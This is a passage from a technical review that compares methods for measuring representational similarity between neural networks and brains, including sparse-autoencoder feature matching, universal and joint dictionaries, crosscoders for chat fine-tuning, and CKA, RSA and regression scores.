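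Both groups have suggested that this affects published findings. Several studies report that alignment between networks rises with model size, and Liu and colleagues propose that this may be because larger models compress their features less. Longon and colleagues speculate that the best-performing models have more superposition, which could explain why better task performance brings diminishing returns in predicting brain activity. These explanations conflict to the extent that the best-performing models are also the largest. Deciding between them would require measuring how strongly each model compresses its features, which an alignment score on activations doesn't do.

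## Ways to compare systems by their extracted features

To compare systems by their features, researchers have to recover each system's features and then work out which features correspond across systems. SAEs help with the first task but not the second, because their latents come in arbitrary order. Latent 500 in one system's SAE has no particular relation to latent 500 in another's. Some methods train a separate dictionary for each system and match the latents afterwards. Others train one dictionary on all the systems, so that the latents share an index. Joint training makes the comparison easier, but it makes agreement between systems weaker evidence that they share features, because the training rewards agreement.

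### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

The simplest design is to train an SAE on each system, run the same inputs through both, and pair the latents whose activity correlates. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this for language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They correlated each latent in one SAE with every latent in the other across tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), then paired it with the one that had the highest correlation. This only works if both models split text into the same tokens, so they only compared models that do.

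They then tested whether the paired latents are related to each other in the same way in both models. They put each model's decoder directions into a table, with paired latents in matching rows, and compared the tables using two scores. For RSA, they measured the distance between every two directions within each model and correlated the two lists of distances. The other score, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), keeps the main directions of variation in each table, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the tables, and averages those correlations. As a null, they shuffled the pairings and computed both scores again.

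For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the feature pairings were shuffled. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The baselines come from only ten shuffles, but the gaps are large.

Neither number measures how many features the two models share. The squared distance between the directions of latents $i$ and $j$ is $G_{ii}+G_{jj}-2G_{ij}$, so RSA on decoder directions compares Gram matrices, and therefore how the directions are arranged. Two systems can have identical features and still get a low RSA score. For example, the two systems in the earlier three-feature example would pair perfectly but score −0.5 on RSA. SVCCA is more lenient because it allows a linear map to stretch the directions it keeps, which probably explains part of the gap between 0.70 and 0.195.

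The scores also depend heavily on which pairs Lan and colleagues kept. They dropped latents that respond most to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common, and many-to-one pairs, in which several latents were matched to the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same small model, dropping the latents for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while dropping those for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. For one pair of layers in two Pythia models, dropping the many-to-one pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

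They dropped the punctuation latents because two latents can peak on the same punctuation mark while responding to different things. For example, a latent that peaks on an exclamation mark after someone's name may respond to names, while its supposed partner, which peaks on an exclamation mark after "ate", may respond to food. If so, both may stand for real features that the pairing failed to match. The published scores cover only the best-matched fifth of the latents. Shuffling the partners tests whether the pairing matters, but it can't show whether the surviving pairs are typical.

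Matching latents could also come from the text alone, because any SAE trained on language may pick up common tokens. To check this, Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia model with randomised weights and compared them with SAEs from the trained model. The scores were very low, and only about 1% of the pairs survived the filters. This is good evidence that the similarity comes from what the models learned, but it is weaker than the 1% figure suggests, because they trained these SAEs on about a hundredth as much text as the public ones. Even in their other comparisons, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived with SAEs of this quality.

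It is hard to tell why a latent has no partner. The other model may lack the feature, its SAE may have missed it, or the filters may have removed it. Even SAEs from different training runs on the same model don't learn all the same latents. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that dissimilar regions don't show that the models lack common features.

The models in that comparison were all transformers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with Mamba models, which carry a running state from one token to the next instead of looking back over all earlier tokens. They used SAEs to isolate features and found that most were similar in the two architectures. Induction circuits, which continue a repeated sequence, also had analogous structures, but Mamba models write a token's information into their state at the next position. If a latent in one model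 responds a token later than its counterpart in the other, a token-by-token correlation will underestimate their similarity, so the matching step isn't neutral even when the SAEs are trained separately.

### One dictionary for several systems

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid matching by making all the models use the same latents. Each model $i$ has its own encoder $W^{(i)}$ and its own decoder $D^{(i)}$, but any encoder's output must be usable by every decoder:

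$$s=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(y^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big),\qquad \hat y^{(j)}=D^{(j)}s\quad\text{for every model } j$$

At each training step, the algorithm picks one model at random, encodes a batch of its activations, and decodes the result into every model's activation space. It adds up the reconstruction errors across all models, then updates the chosen model's encoder and decoder. Over many steps, a given latent, such as latent 500, has to become useful for reconstructing every model's activations.

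Thasarathan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on three image models: DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images; SigLIP, which learns from images with captions; and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify. To see how widely the models share a latent, they calculated what fraction $p_i$ of its firings came from each model $i$, and then the entropy

$$\mathrm{FE}=-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i$$

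A latent scores 1 if it fires equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it divides its firings equally between two, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 latents scored 1, and a second cluster scored around 0.6, which is consistent with latents shared by two of the models. The few that scored near zero included several that fired only for DINOv2, on perspective cues such as lines converging in the distance.

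A latent with high entropy doesn't necessarily represent the same thing in every model, since it could fire equally often in each but on different images. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also counted how often a latent fires in all three models on the same image patch. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened in more than half of all firings, and the proportion declined for less important latents.

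They also report that the more often a latent fires jointly, the more it contributes to rebuilding the activations, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among latents with over 1,000 joint firings. They conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Some of this correlation probably comes from their measure of importance, which uses the latent's average activity. A latent that fires often tends to have both a higher average and more joint firings.

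Joint training also changes what the dictionary contains. When Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model alone, only 23% of the directions for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5. They interpret the rest as shared concepts that separate training misses. But any latent that helps predict one model's activations from another's lowers the loss, even if it doesn't represent a single feature. If one model has a feature for cows and another has one for pasture, a single latent could represent both when cows and pasture appear together in the training images.

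Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, think the universal SAE aligns the models too loosely, because each encoder can still choose different latents for the same image. Their method chooses the active latents jointly. Each encoder gives every latent a score $h^{(i)}$, the method adds the scores across models, and only the $k$ latents with the highest totals may be active in any of them:

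$$I=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_i h^{(i)}\Big),\qquad s^{(i)}_j=\max\big(0,h^{(i)}_j\big)\ \text{if } j\in I,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

Suppose there are three latents and only one may be active. One model gives them scores of 9, 1 and 4, and the other gives 0.5, 5 and 3. The totals are 9.5, 6 and 7, so both models must use the first latent, although the second model responded to it least. A further loss term trains each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

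Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained 8,192 latents on DINO and on the image and text halves of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. For each latent and each model, they counted the labels on the 50 test images where the latent was most active. They compared two models' label counts $a_c$ and $b_c$ using the Jaccard similarity $\sum_c\min(a_c,b_c)/\sum_c\max(a_c,b_c)$, which is 1 if the counts are identical.

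| Training | Mean Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Joint selection, with cross-rebuilding (SPARC) | 0.80 |
| Joint selection, without cross-rebuilding | 0.73 |
| Separate selection, with cross-rebuilding | 0.26 |
| Separate selection, without cross-rebuilding | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from joint selection, which may inflate the 0.80. A latent can be active only on images for which the joint selection picked it, so its lists of 50 images come from the same pool in every model. If the selection picked a latent for exactly 50 images and it was active in both models each time, the two lists would be identical even if the latent represented something different in each model.

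The comparison with the universal SAE also needs care, because the method may have trained badly on this experiment's mixture of images and text. It explained only 11% of the variance in DINO's activations when rebuilding them from DINO's own latents, whereas DINOv2 was the model it rebuilt best in Thasarathan and colleagues' experiments.

Joint selection also has a drawback for the individual models. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues predicted image labels from the single best latent, the full method did worse on all three models than at least one version with separate selection. But its latents carried over well between models. On average, one model's latents explained 51% of the variance in another's activations, compared with 29% for the universal SAE.

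Both methods keep a separate set of directions for each model and align only the numbering. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) try to make the models share the directions themselves. They use fixed random projections to map every model's activations into a space of the same size, then pass them all through one encoder. For each latent, a learned gate between 0 and 1 divides the latent's activity between a shared dictionary and a dictionary private to each model. A separate loss term encourages the same shared latents to activate at similar strengths across models.

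On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private dictionaries raised this to 60%. A standard SAE trained on a single model explained 71%. Zhu and Luo compare their 54% with the variance that one model's latents explain in another under the older methods, which was 20% for the universal SAE and 41% for SPARC. These figures measure different things, because the older methods' figures come from rebuilding one model's activations from another model's latents, while the 54% comes from rebuilding each model's activations from its own latents.

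Their retrieval test is closer to a test of sharing. They took an image's representation in one model, kept only the shared part, and searched for the same image among another model's representations. This worked up to a hundred times better than searching with the projected activations. But that baseline was almost certain to do badly, because each model has a different random projection, so the projected activations have no axes in common.

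The private dictionaries should in principle show which features only one model has. However, one loss term trains the shared dictionary to reconstruct everything by itself, which biases the method towards classifying latents as shared. Zhu and Luo also say that the split depends on how strongly training pushes the gate towards 0 or 1, and that they know of no principled way to choose this setting.

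### Crosscoders and what fine-tuning changes

Researchers often care more about a difference than about what two models share. A company trains a base model on a large body of text and then fine-tunes it to behave as a chat assistant, and it would be useful to know which features the second step added. The crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an SAE for this purpose. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the version for two models. Its encoder reads both models' activations together and produces a single activity $f_j$ for each latent, but each latent has two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If a latent is useless for rebuilding the base model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. The crosscoder's measure of difference compares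 the two lengths:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

A value of 1 means only the chat model uses the latent, 0 means only the base model does, and about 0.5 means both do. Lindsey and colleagues interpreted latents with values near 1 as new concepts from fine-tuning.

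The trouble comes from how the original crosscoder enforces sparsity. It adds a penalty for each latent, proportional to

$$f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared feature look unique to the chat model. The first, which they call complete shrinkage, affects features that are present in the base model but weaker there. A simplified calculation shows how it happens. Suppose a latent has activity 1 whenever it is on, and its feature contributes a vector of length $c$ to the base model's activations. If the crosscoder gives the base direction length $w$, it pays $(c-w)^2$ in rebuilding error and $\lambda w$ in penalty, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. The cheapest choice is

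$$w=\max\big(0,\;c-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)$$

With $\lambda=0.4$, a feature of length 1 in the chat model gets a direction of length 0.8. If the same feature has length 0.2 in the base model, its direction there gets length 0, so $\Delta_j$ is 1. The latent looks new, although the base model already had the feature at a fifth of the strength.

The other problem is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared feature with one latent that has both directions, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together. The penalty is the same either way, because $f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+f\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$ doesn't depend on whether the directions belong to one latent or two. So the penalty doesn't stop the crosscoder from splitting one shared feature into two latents that each appear specific to one model.

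To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only latent and ask how much of its chat direction would help to explain the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

They divide this by the corresponding number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to chat, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it fails to reconstruct. Shrinkage leaves the feature in the part that isn't reconstructed, while decoupling puts it in the reconstructed part, under other latents.

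When tested on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original design labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, and most of them failed this check. The proposed fix replaces the penalty with a fixed budget, called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. The budget doesn't directly penalize the length of a direction, so weak directions can survive, and splitting a feature into two latents takes up two places in the budget instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents from this version passed the check. They include latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several reasons to refuse a request.

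Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added a group of them to the base model's activations, ran the modified activations through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the latents that $\Delta_j$ ranked as more chat-specific reduced this difference by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. In the original crosscoder, ranking by $\Delta_j$ didn't identify the latents with the larger effect.

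This supports a claimed difference better than the other designs do, but it has limitations. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct affected behaviour at least as much as the part it captured. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Finally, the check tests for the feature in the base model only along the chat model's direction. That is reasonable after fine-tuning, which starts from the base model's weights, but it could miss a feature that has moved to another direction, and it wouldn't work for two networks trained separately.

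### Predicting one model's concepts from the other

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, extract a dictionary from one model at a time and need no matching. They cut images of one class, such as barbells, into patches, record a layer's activations, and factor these into ten concepts with non-negative strengths. Then they fit a linear map that predicts each concept's strength from the other model's activations, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. A concept's similarity is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths. Each concept has its own score, so researchers can see which ones the other model lacks.

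The first test of this method used a deliberately planted difference between two image models. One model was trained on bird photographs in which a pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider. The other was trained on photographs in which the square appeared at random on half of all pictures, so it carried no information about species. The first model developed a concept for pink squares, but predictions of that concept from the second model's activations had a similarity of about 0 to the original. Predictions of two other concepts from the first model still had high similarity.

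In ordinary image models, most concepts scored above 0.6, but a few that mattered a lot to the model's decisions scored low. One was a ResNet-50 concept for hands lifting a barbell. A small vision transformer's prediction of this concept responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. To check that such gaps matter, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced the real concept strengths with the predicted ones and ran the result through the first model's classifier. Its decisions changed more when the concept was important and the prediction was poor.

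The method's weak point is its linear map, which recovers compressed features poorly. In the running example of 1,000 features in 100 neurons, a concept's similarity would average about 0.32, even though the system has every feature. A low similarity may therefore mean that the other model has the concept in superposition. Superposition is a weaker explanation for a value near 0, like the pink square's. Ten concepts per class is also far fewer than the number of features a layer might hold in superposition, so each concept may itself be a mixture of features.

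The methods differ most in whether they can show that a system lacks a feature, and in how much of the measured agreement between systems results from the methods' own training.

| Design | What it assumes | Can it show that a feature is absent? | Does training push the systems together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, then matching | Both SAEs recover the features, and shared features respond to the same inputs | No; an SAE or the pairing may have missed it | No, but filtering favours pairs that agree |
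| Universal SAE | Latents from one model can rebuild the activations of all the others | Only as a hint, when a latent fires in one model alone | Yes, through rebuilding across models |
| SPARC | The same latents should be active in every model on the same input | Hardly; the models select latents jointly | Yes, most directly |
| Shared and private dictionaries with a gate | Each latent is mainly shared or mainly private | Only as far as the gate setting is right | Yes, through the alignment loss |
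| Crosscoder | One activity per latent describes both models | Partly, with BatchTopK and the check on the base activations | Partly; both models share each latent's activity, but the original penalty can also split shared features |
| Concept regression | A linear map can read the concept from the other model's activations | Only that no linear map finds it | No for the concepts; the linear map is fitted to find agreement |

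## The case for comparing activations directly

Comparing extracted features is designed to ignore how each system arranges them. Defenders of activation scores object that the arrangement matters, because it determines what a later layer of a network, or the next area of a brain, can easily read out. On this view, an activation score is correct to differ between systems that arrange the same features differently.

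### Scores as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) formalize this idea in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They assume that the layers or brain regions just downstream of a system can readily access anything a linear decoder can extract from it. They then show that several standard similarity scores measure how well linear readouts from two systems agree.

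Take a decoding task that assigns a target value to each of $N$ inputs, and let the vector $t$ hold these values. A readout from system $X$ is a weighted sum of its neurons, $Xw$. The best weights maximise

$$\frac1N\,t^\top Xw-\frac12\,w^\top\Omega_Xw,\qquad \Omega_X=a\,C_X+b\,I,\qquad C_X=\frac1N X^\top X$$

The first term rewards a readout that follows the target. The second is a cost, where $a$ penalises the activity of the readout unit, as an energy budget would, and $b$ penalises strong weights, as the expense of building strong synapses would. Setting the gradient to zero gives $w^*=\frac1N\Omega_X^{-1}X^\top t$, so the readout is

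$$Xw^*=K_Xt,\qquad K_X=\frac1N X\,\Omega_X^{-1}X^\top$$

The same steps for the other system give $K_Yt$, and the agreement between the two readouts is their inner product, $t^\top K_XK_Y\,t$. Most systems serve many tasks, so Harvey and colleagues average over them. If the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average is $\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)$. Now let only strong weights carry a cost ($a=0$), and divide by the strength of each system's own readouts:

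$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F\,\lVert K_Y\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}=\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)$$

So linear CKA is the average agreement between the best readouts when large weights are penalized. If only the readout's activity is penalized ($b=0$), the same ratio is a score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the second step of the SVCCA score that Lan and colleagues used. This CCA score does not change under any invertible linear map of the activations.

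This makes the low scores from compressed systems look less like a mistake, because a linear reader would get different signals from each system. In the earlier example, two unrelated arrangements of the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons have a CKA of about 0.09. If we fit the best least-squares readout of one shared feature to each system, each readout explains about 10% of the feature's variance on average. The two readouts correlate at only about 0.1, because most of their output is interference that differs between the systems.

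Kornblith and colleagues have some evidence that CKA tracks what a linear classifier can extract from a layer. They trained image classifiers of several depths and fitted a logistic regression classifier to each layer. In the shallower networks, its accuracy kept improving from layer to layer, but in a network eight times as deep, it no longer improved consistently. The linear CKA between layers, which is computed without labels, was consistent with these results.

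The weakness is the choice of tasks to average over. With uncorrelated targets, a task can assign opposite values to two nearly identical photographs of the same cat, which few real tasks do. Unlike ordinary CKA, a more general result from Harvey and colleagues, $\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_tK_Y)$ with $K_t=\mathbb E[tt^\top]$, lets a researcher give more weight to the tasks that matter.

### Choosing what a score ignores

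The second argument is that the research question should decide which differences a score ignores, since every score ignores some. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score that ignores every invertible linear map can't tell systems apart once they have as many independent neurons as there are inputs. For example, the last hidden layer of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, has 2,048 neurons, so with 500 test images such a score would probably rate the trained network and an untrained copy as identical.

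Stretching also affects how quickly a linear readout learns. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the readout's error along a direction of variance $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=0.5$, halving the error takes one step along a direction of variance 1 and about 138 steps along a direction of variance 0.01. Both directions are linearly decodable, but a readout with limited training time will mostly use the first.

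Williams, Kunz and colleagues developed shape metrics in 2021 as a way to make the choice explicit. The best-known one, as Harvey and colleagues describe it, is the Procrustes distance, the distance that remains after rotating or reflecting one system's responses onto the other's as closely as possible:

$$\mathcal P(X,Y)=\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert X-YR\rVert_F$$

Linear CKA ignores rotation but not stretching. A researcher who thinks stretching is partly meaningful can replace the cost matrix above with $(1-\alpha)C_X+\alpha I$ and choose an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ this gives a CCA-based score, which ignores stretching, and at $\alpha=1$ it gives linear CKA. Values in between partly ignore stretching.

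Harvey and colleagues proved that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised systems is small, their readouts must be close on average. Close readouts imply a small Procrustes distance only if $K_X$ and $K_Y$ differ along few dimensions. Let $R_\Delta$ be the participation ratio of their difference, which is an effective count of those dimensions. If both systems are scaled so that $K_X$ and $K_Y$ have trace 1, and they are at the greatest possible Procrustes distance, the average squared distance between their readouts is $4/R_\Delta$. This is 2 when $R_\Delta$ is 2 but only 0.04 when $R_\Delta$ is 100. The readouts in the second case are close mainly because both are small in magnitude. Linear CKA divides by their magnitude, so it would still be 0.

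### If any decoding is allowed

Nonlinear extraction can ignore far more than stretching. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) contains a definition that takes this to the limit. It counts two representations $y_a$ and $y_b$ of an input $x$ as similar if each holds all the information about the input that the other holds:

$$I(x;\,y_b\mid y_a)=I(x;\,y_a\mid y_b)=0$$

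Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, the information about $x$ that the first representation adds once the second is known. Any invertible scrambling of the activations satisfies the definition. An encrypted photograph and its original also satisfy it, although no downstream neuron could detect a wheel in the encrypted version. Allowing every decoder makes the comparison useless, because all systems that keep the input's information then count as alike.

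Those who favor comparing features reply that sparsity limits which decodings count. Liu and colleagues allow only linear mixtures of sparse features that meet the conditions of compressed sensing. If a system doesn't meet these conditions, the recovered features contain errors and the alignment score falls. They think the score should fall, because a system that can separate two features differs in content from one that can't.

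This reply does address the encrypted photograph. Encrypted pixel values aren't a linear mixture of features like wheels and faces, so a sparse dictionary learned from them would contain nothing that matches an image network's dictionary. The original pixels wouldn't match a late layer either, because a wheel can appear anywhere and at any size, and no single direction in pixel space represents it.

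But the reply doesn't settle whether a later layer can use the features. Recovering a sparse feature may take an algorithm such as $\ell_1$ minimisation, while a single layer only takes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinearity. As a rough illustration, suppose the next layer in the running example has one unit per feature. Each unit projects the activations of the 100 neurons onto its feature's direction and fires if the result exceeds a threshold. An active feature contributes 1 to its own unit, and the other active features contribute interference.

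| Active features | Threshold | False alarms per input | Active features missed | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | fewer than 1 | almost none | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.5 | about 40 | fewer than 1 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.8 | about 3 | about 2 | 0.09 |

These figures come from a calculation for random Gaussian arrangements, not from trained networks, and a trained layer could have better weights. The case with eight active features gives some support to comparing activations directly, because this simple layer makes several mistakes on every input, although $\ell_1$ minimisation would usually recover all eight. With two active features, the layer reads them almost perfectly, even though the CKA between two such systems is just as low. In that case, a single threshold is enough to break the premise that downstream readers are linear.

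An SAE is a fairly weak decoder by this standard, since its encoder is close to what a single layer does. It's therefore hard to argue that the rest of the network can't access a feature an SAE recovers accurately. The objection is more convincing against stronger decoders.

### No fitted model between data and score

The third, practical argument is that RSA and linear CKA have no trained parameters, so anyone with the same recordings and settings gets the same number. With an SAE, the result can also depend on the number of latents, how many may be active, the training data, the random starting weights, and the filtering and joint training described in the previous section. When a feature-based score is low, it's unclear whether the systems or the SAEs are responsible.

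RSA, CKA and the matching scores have this advantage. Regression also fits a model, but the model is linear and researchers can check it on held-out inputs.

In brain data the advantage is smaller, because the choice of recording sites affects the score much as a set of weights would. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) consider a brain area made of $K$ patches that respond to different things and contribute equally, without overlap, to the area's similarity table. The table computed from an electrode array in one patch then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt K$ with the table for the whole area. With 16 patches that is 0.25, even though the array recorded from that same area. More electrodes in the same patch wouldn't help. Kang and colleagues correct for a different problem, in which the recorded neurons are few but drawn at random. A linear map from the whole area could still predict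 the array's recordings perfectly.

### The same function with different scores

The most serious objection to activation scores is that they can change even when the network computes the same function. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it's positive and zero otherwise. If you double one such neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, its activations double but the network's output stays the same for every input. Linear CKA isn't invariant to scaling neurons by different amounts, so its score changes.

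In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) measured the size of that difference in three trained image networks (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet). Armenta rescaled each network's neurons by random factors between 0 and 2, adjusted the weights to preserve the network's function, and compared the last hidden layer before and after on 25,000 images. Armenta repeated this 50 times per network. The comparisons used a version of linear CKA that corrects for the upward bias of small samples.

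| Pair | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| A network and its rescaled copy | 0.90–0.94 |
| Two different architectures | 0.36–0.54 |
| A trained network and the same architecture with random weights | 0.01–0.06 |

Linear CKA puts the three kinds of pair in the right order, with wide gaps between them, which is a decent result for a score that many people use only to rank systems. But a pair that computes exactly the same function can still score up to 0.1 below a perfect 1, so a gap of a few hundredths between two candidate models may not reflect any difference in what they compute. RSA ranged from 0.84 to 0.96 on the rescaled copies. CCA without truncation would have given exactly 1 because it ignores such rescaling, but it has the drawback that Kornblith and colleagues pointed out.

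CKA can fall below the range of 0.90 to 0.94. Armenta notes that a wider range of factors would produce a larger shift. The shift also depends on the correlations between neurons. For uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, factors between 0 and 2 would give a CKA of about 0.75.

There are function-preserving changes that do much more damage. Yamins and Nayebi prove that two systems can compute the same function, and predict each other perfectly through a linear map, while their linear CKA tends to zero. Copying neurons is enough. Suppose two networks each have one neuron for feature 1 and one for feature 2, with the features uncorrelated and of equal variance. Give the first network $r$ copies of its neuron for feature 1, and the second $r$ copies of its neuron for feature 2, and divide the outgoing weights among the copies so that neither output changes. In the first network's similarity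 table, feature 1 now counts $r$ times as much as feature 2, and in the second it's the other way round. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2r}{r^2+1}$$

Three copies give 0.60, ten give 0.20 and a hundred give 0.02. The regression score is 1 in both directions throughout.

This example involves no superposition, and extracting features doesn't automatically solve the problem. If an SAE's decoder directions all have length 1, as many implementations require, the latent for the copied feature must be $\sqrt r$ times as active as the other. Linear CKA on the latents then gives the same low score. Rescaling every latent to the same variance would bring the score back to 1, but regression on the original activations requires neither feature extraction nor rescaling.

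Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a fuller account for networks with one hidden layer. They show that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the hidden activations in just three ways: by rescaling features, duplicating them, or adding new ones. The table of inner products between inputs is a sum with one term per neuron,

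$$XX^\top=\sum_j x_jx_j^\top$$

where $x_j$ holds neuron $j$'s responses to all inputs. A new neuron with outgoing weights of zero adds a term to this sum and nothing to the output.

Theiss and colleagues demonstrated the effect on networks that solve XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from random starting weights produced two families of two-neuron networks, which solve the task with different functions and have nearly uncorrelated similarity tables. They then took a network from one family and added a neuron with no effect on the output, duplicated it and rescaled the copies. The network's function stayed the same, but its similarity table moved towards that of the other family. Such changes can make the tables nearly uncorrelated for networks with the same function and highly correlated for networks with different functions. *Not all solutions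 are created equal* (2026) had earlier shown a similar separation between function and activations in a two-layer linear network, where a random walk through the weights keeps changing the hidden activations while the output stays fixed.

Added neurons are a problem for feature comparison too. An SAE is trained on activations without using the outgoing weights, so it would normally learn a latent for a feature even if the network never uses that feature. Comparing dictionaries would then show a difference between two networks that compute the same function.

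A defender of activation scores can reply that the readout interpretation concerns what a new readout could extract, not what the existing weights do. If large weights are penalised, a neuron with doubled activations is easier to read because it needs a smaller weight, so linear CKA should reflect the doubling. I find this a convincing defence of the theorem, but it means that nobody should treat a CKA score as a measure of functional similarity.

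The second reply is that training doesn't select randomly among equivalent networks. Theiss and colleagues establish conditions under which the solution with the smallest weights has a unique geometry, in which each feature counts according to how much it contributes to the function. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear CKA between networks trained from different random starts approached 1 as layers became wider, which would be unlikely if training duplicated and rescaled features arbitrarily.

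Yamins and Nayebi go further and argue that if two networks are minimal (have no redundant units) and the task is hard enough, linear agreement between their final layers generally forces agreement in the earlier layers, down to individual neurons. Trained networks of this kind would arrange their features across neurons in related ways, leaving little for feature extraction to correct. Some neuron tuning is in fact shared across systems. But Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains come close to the minimality their theorem requires. For networks that aren't minimal, they propose removing the duplicated and unused parts before calculating RSA or CKA, though this can't restore features that a recording missed.

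Liu and colleagues don't dispute the readout interpretation, and Williams is an author of both papers. In their view, activation scores are valid but measure something other than how many features two systems share.

There is little evidence on which score best predicts behaviour. Yamins and Nayebi expect regression to do better than RSA and CKA among high-performing models, because duplicates and rescaling don't affect it. But Bo and colleagues (2024) found that RSA and CKA correlated better with behavioural measures than regression did. Yamins and Nayebi answer that many of the networks in that comparison had random filters and performed poorly, so the theory doesn't cover them. They haven't yet tested their prediction on networks that perform well.

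## Do real systems store the same features in different arrangements?

Two unrelated arrangements of the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons have a similarity score of about 0.09, but that figure comes from random matrices. Two real systems would score that low only if each had many more features than neurons, arranged them independently of the other system, and spread its variance fairly evenly across them. The evidence that real systems have many more features than neurons is indirect, the evidence on whether they arrange them independently is mixed, and their variance is probably far from even.

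### More features than neurons

Nobody knows how to count the features in a trained network. Liu and colleagues assume superposition because of growing evidence that single neurons in networks and brains respond to several unrelated things. This is weak evidence because, as Shi and colleagues point out, rotating the activation space also produces such neurons. An SAE doesn't reveal the number of features, since the researcher chooses how many latents it has. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, for example, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) used SAEs with 16,384 latents for every model, whatever its width.

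Capacity provides a better argument. Yamins and Nayebi note that language models keep improving over wide ranges as they grow and train on more data, which suggests that they use the extra neurons. A network that is short of neurons can represent more features if the features share them. It is less clear how far this sharing can go, because the network has to compute with its features as well as store them. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem that, for families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute every task in the family than a layer needs to store the answers. The compressed-sensing thresholds concern only storage, so they may overstate how many features a layer can hold when the network also has to compute with them.

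Even heavy packing lowers a similarity score only if the systems arrange their features differently, so it matters a lot whether training leads different systems to the same arrangement.

### Shared tuning in brains and image networks

The toy models that Longon and colleagues trained from different random starts arranged the same features differently. But visual neuroscience has plenty of evidence for similar arrangements, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The same kinds of cell recur across individuals and species, from edge-sensitive cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to cells that respond to faces. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that some prominent features reliably get their own neurons.

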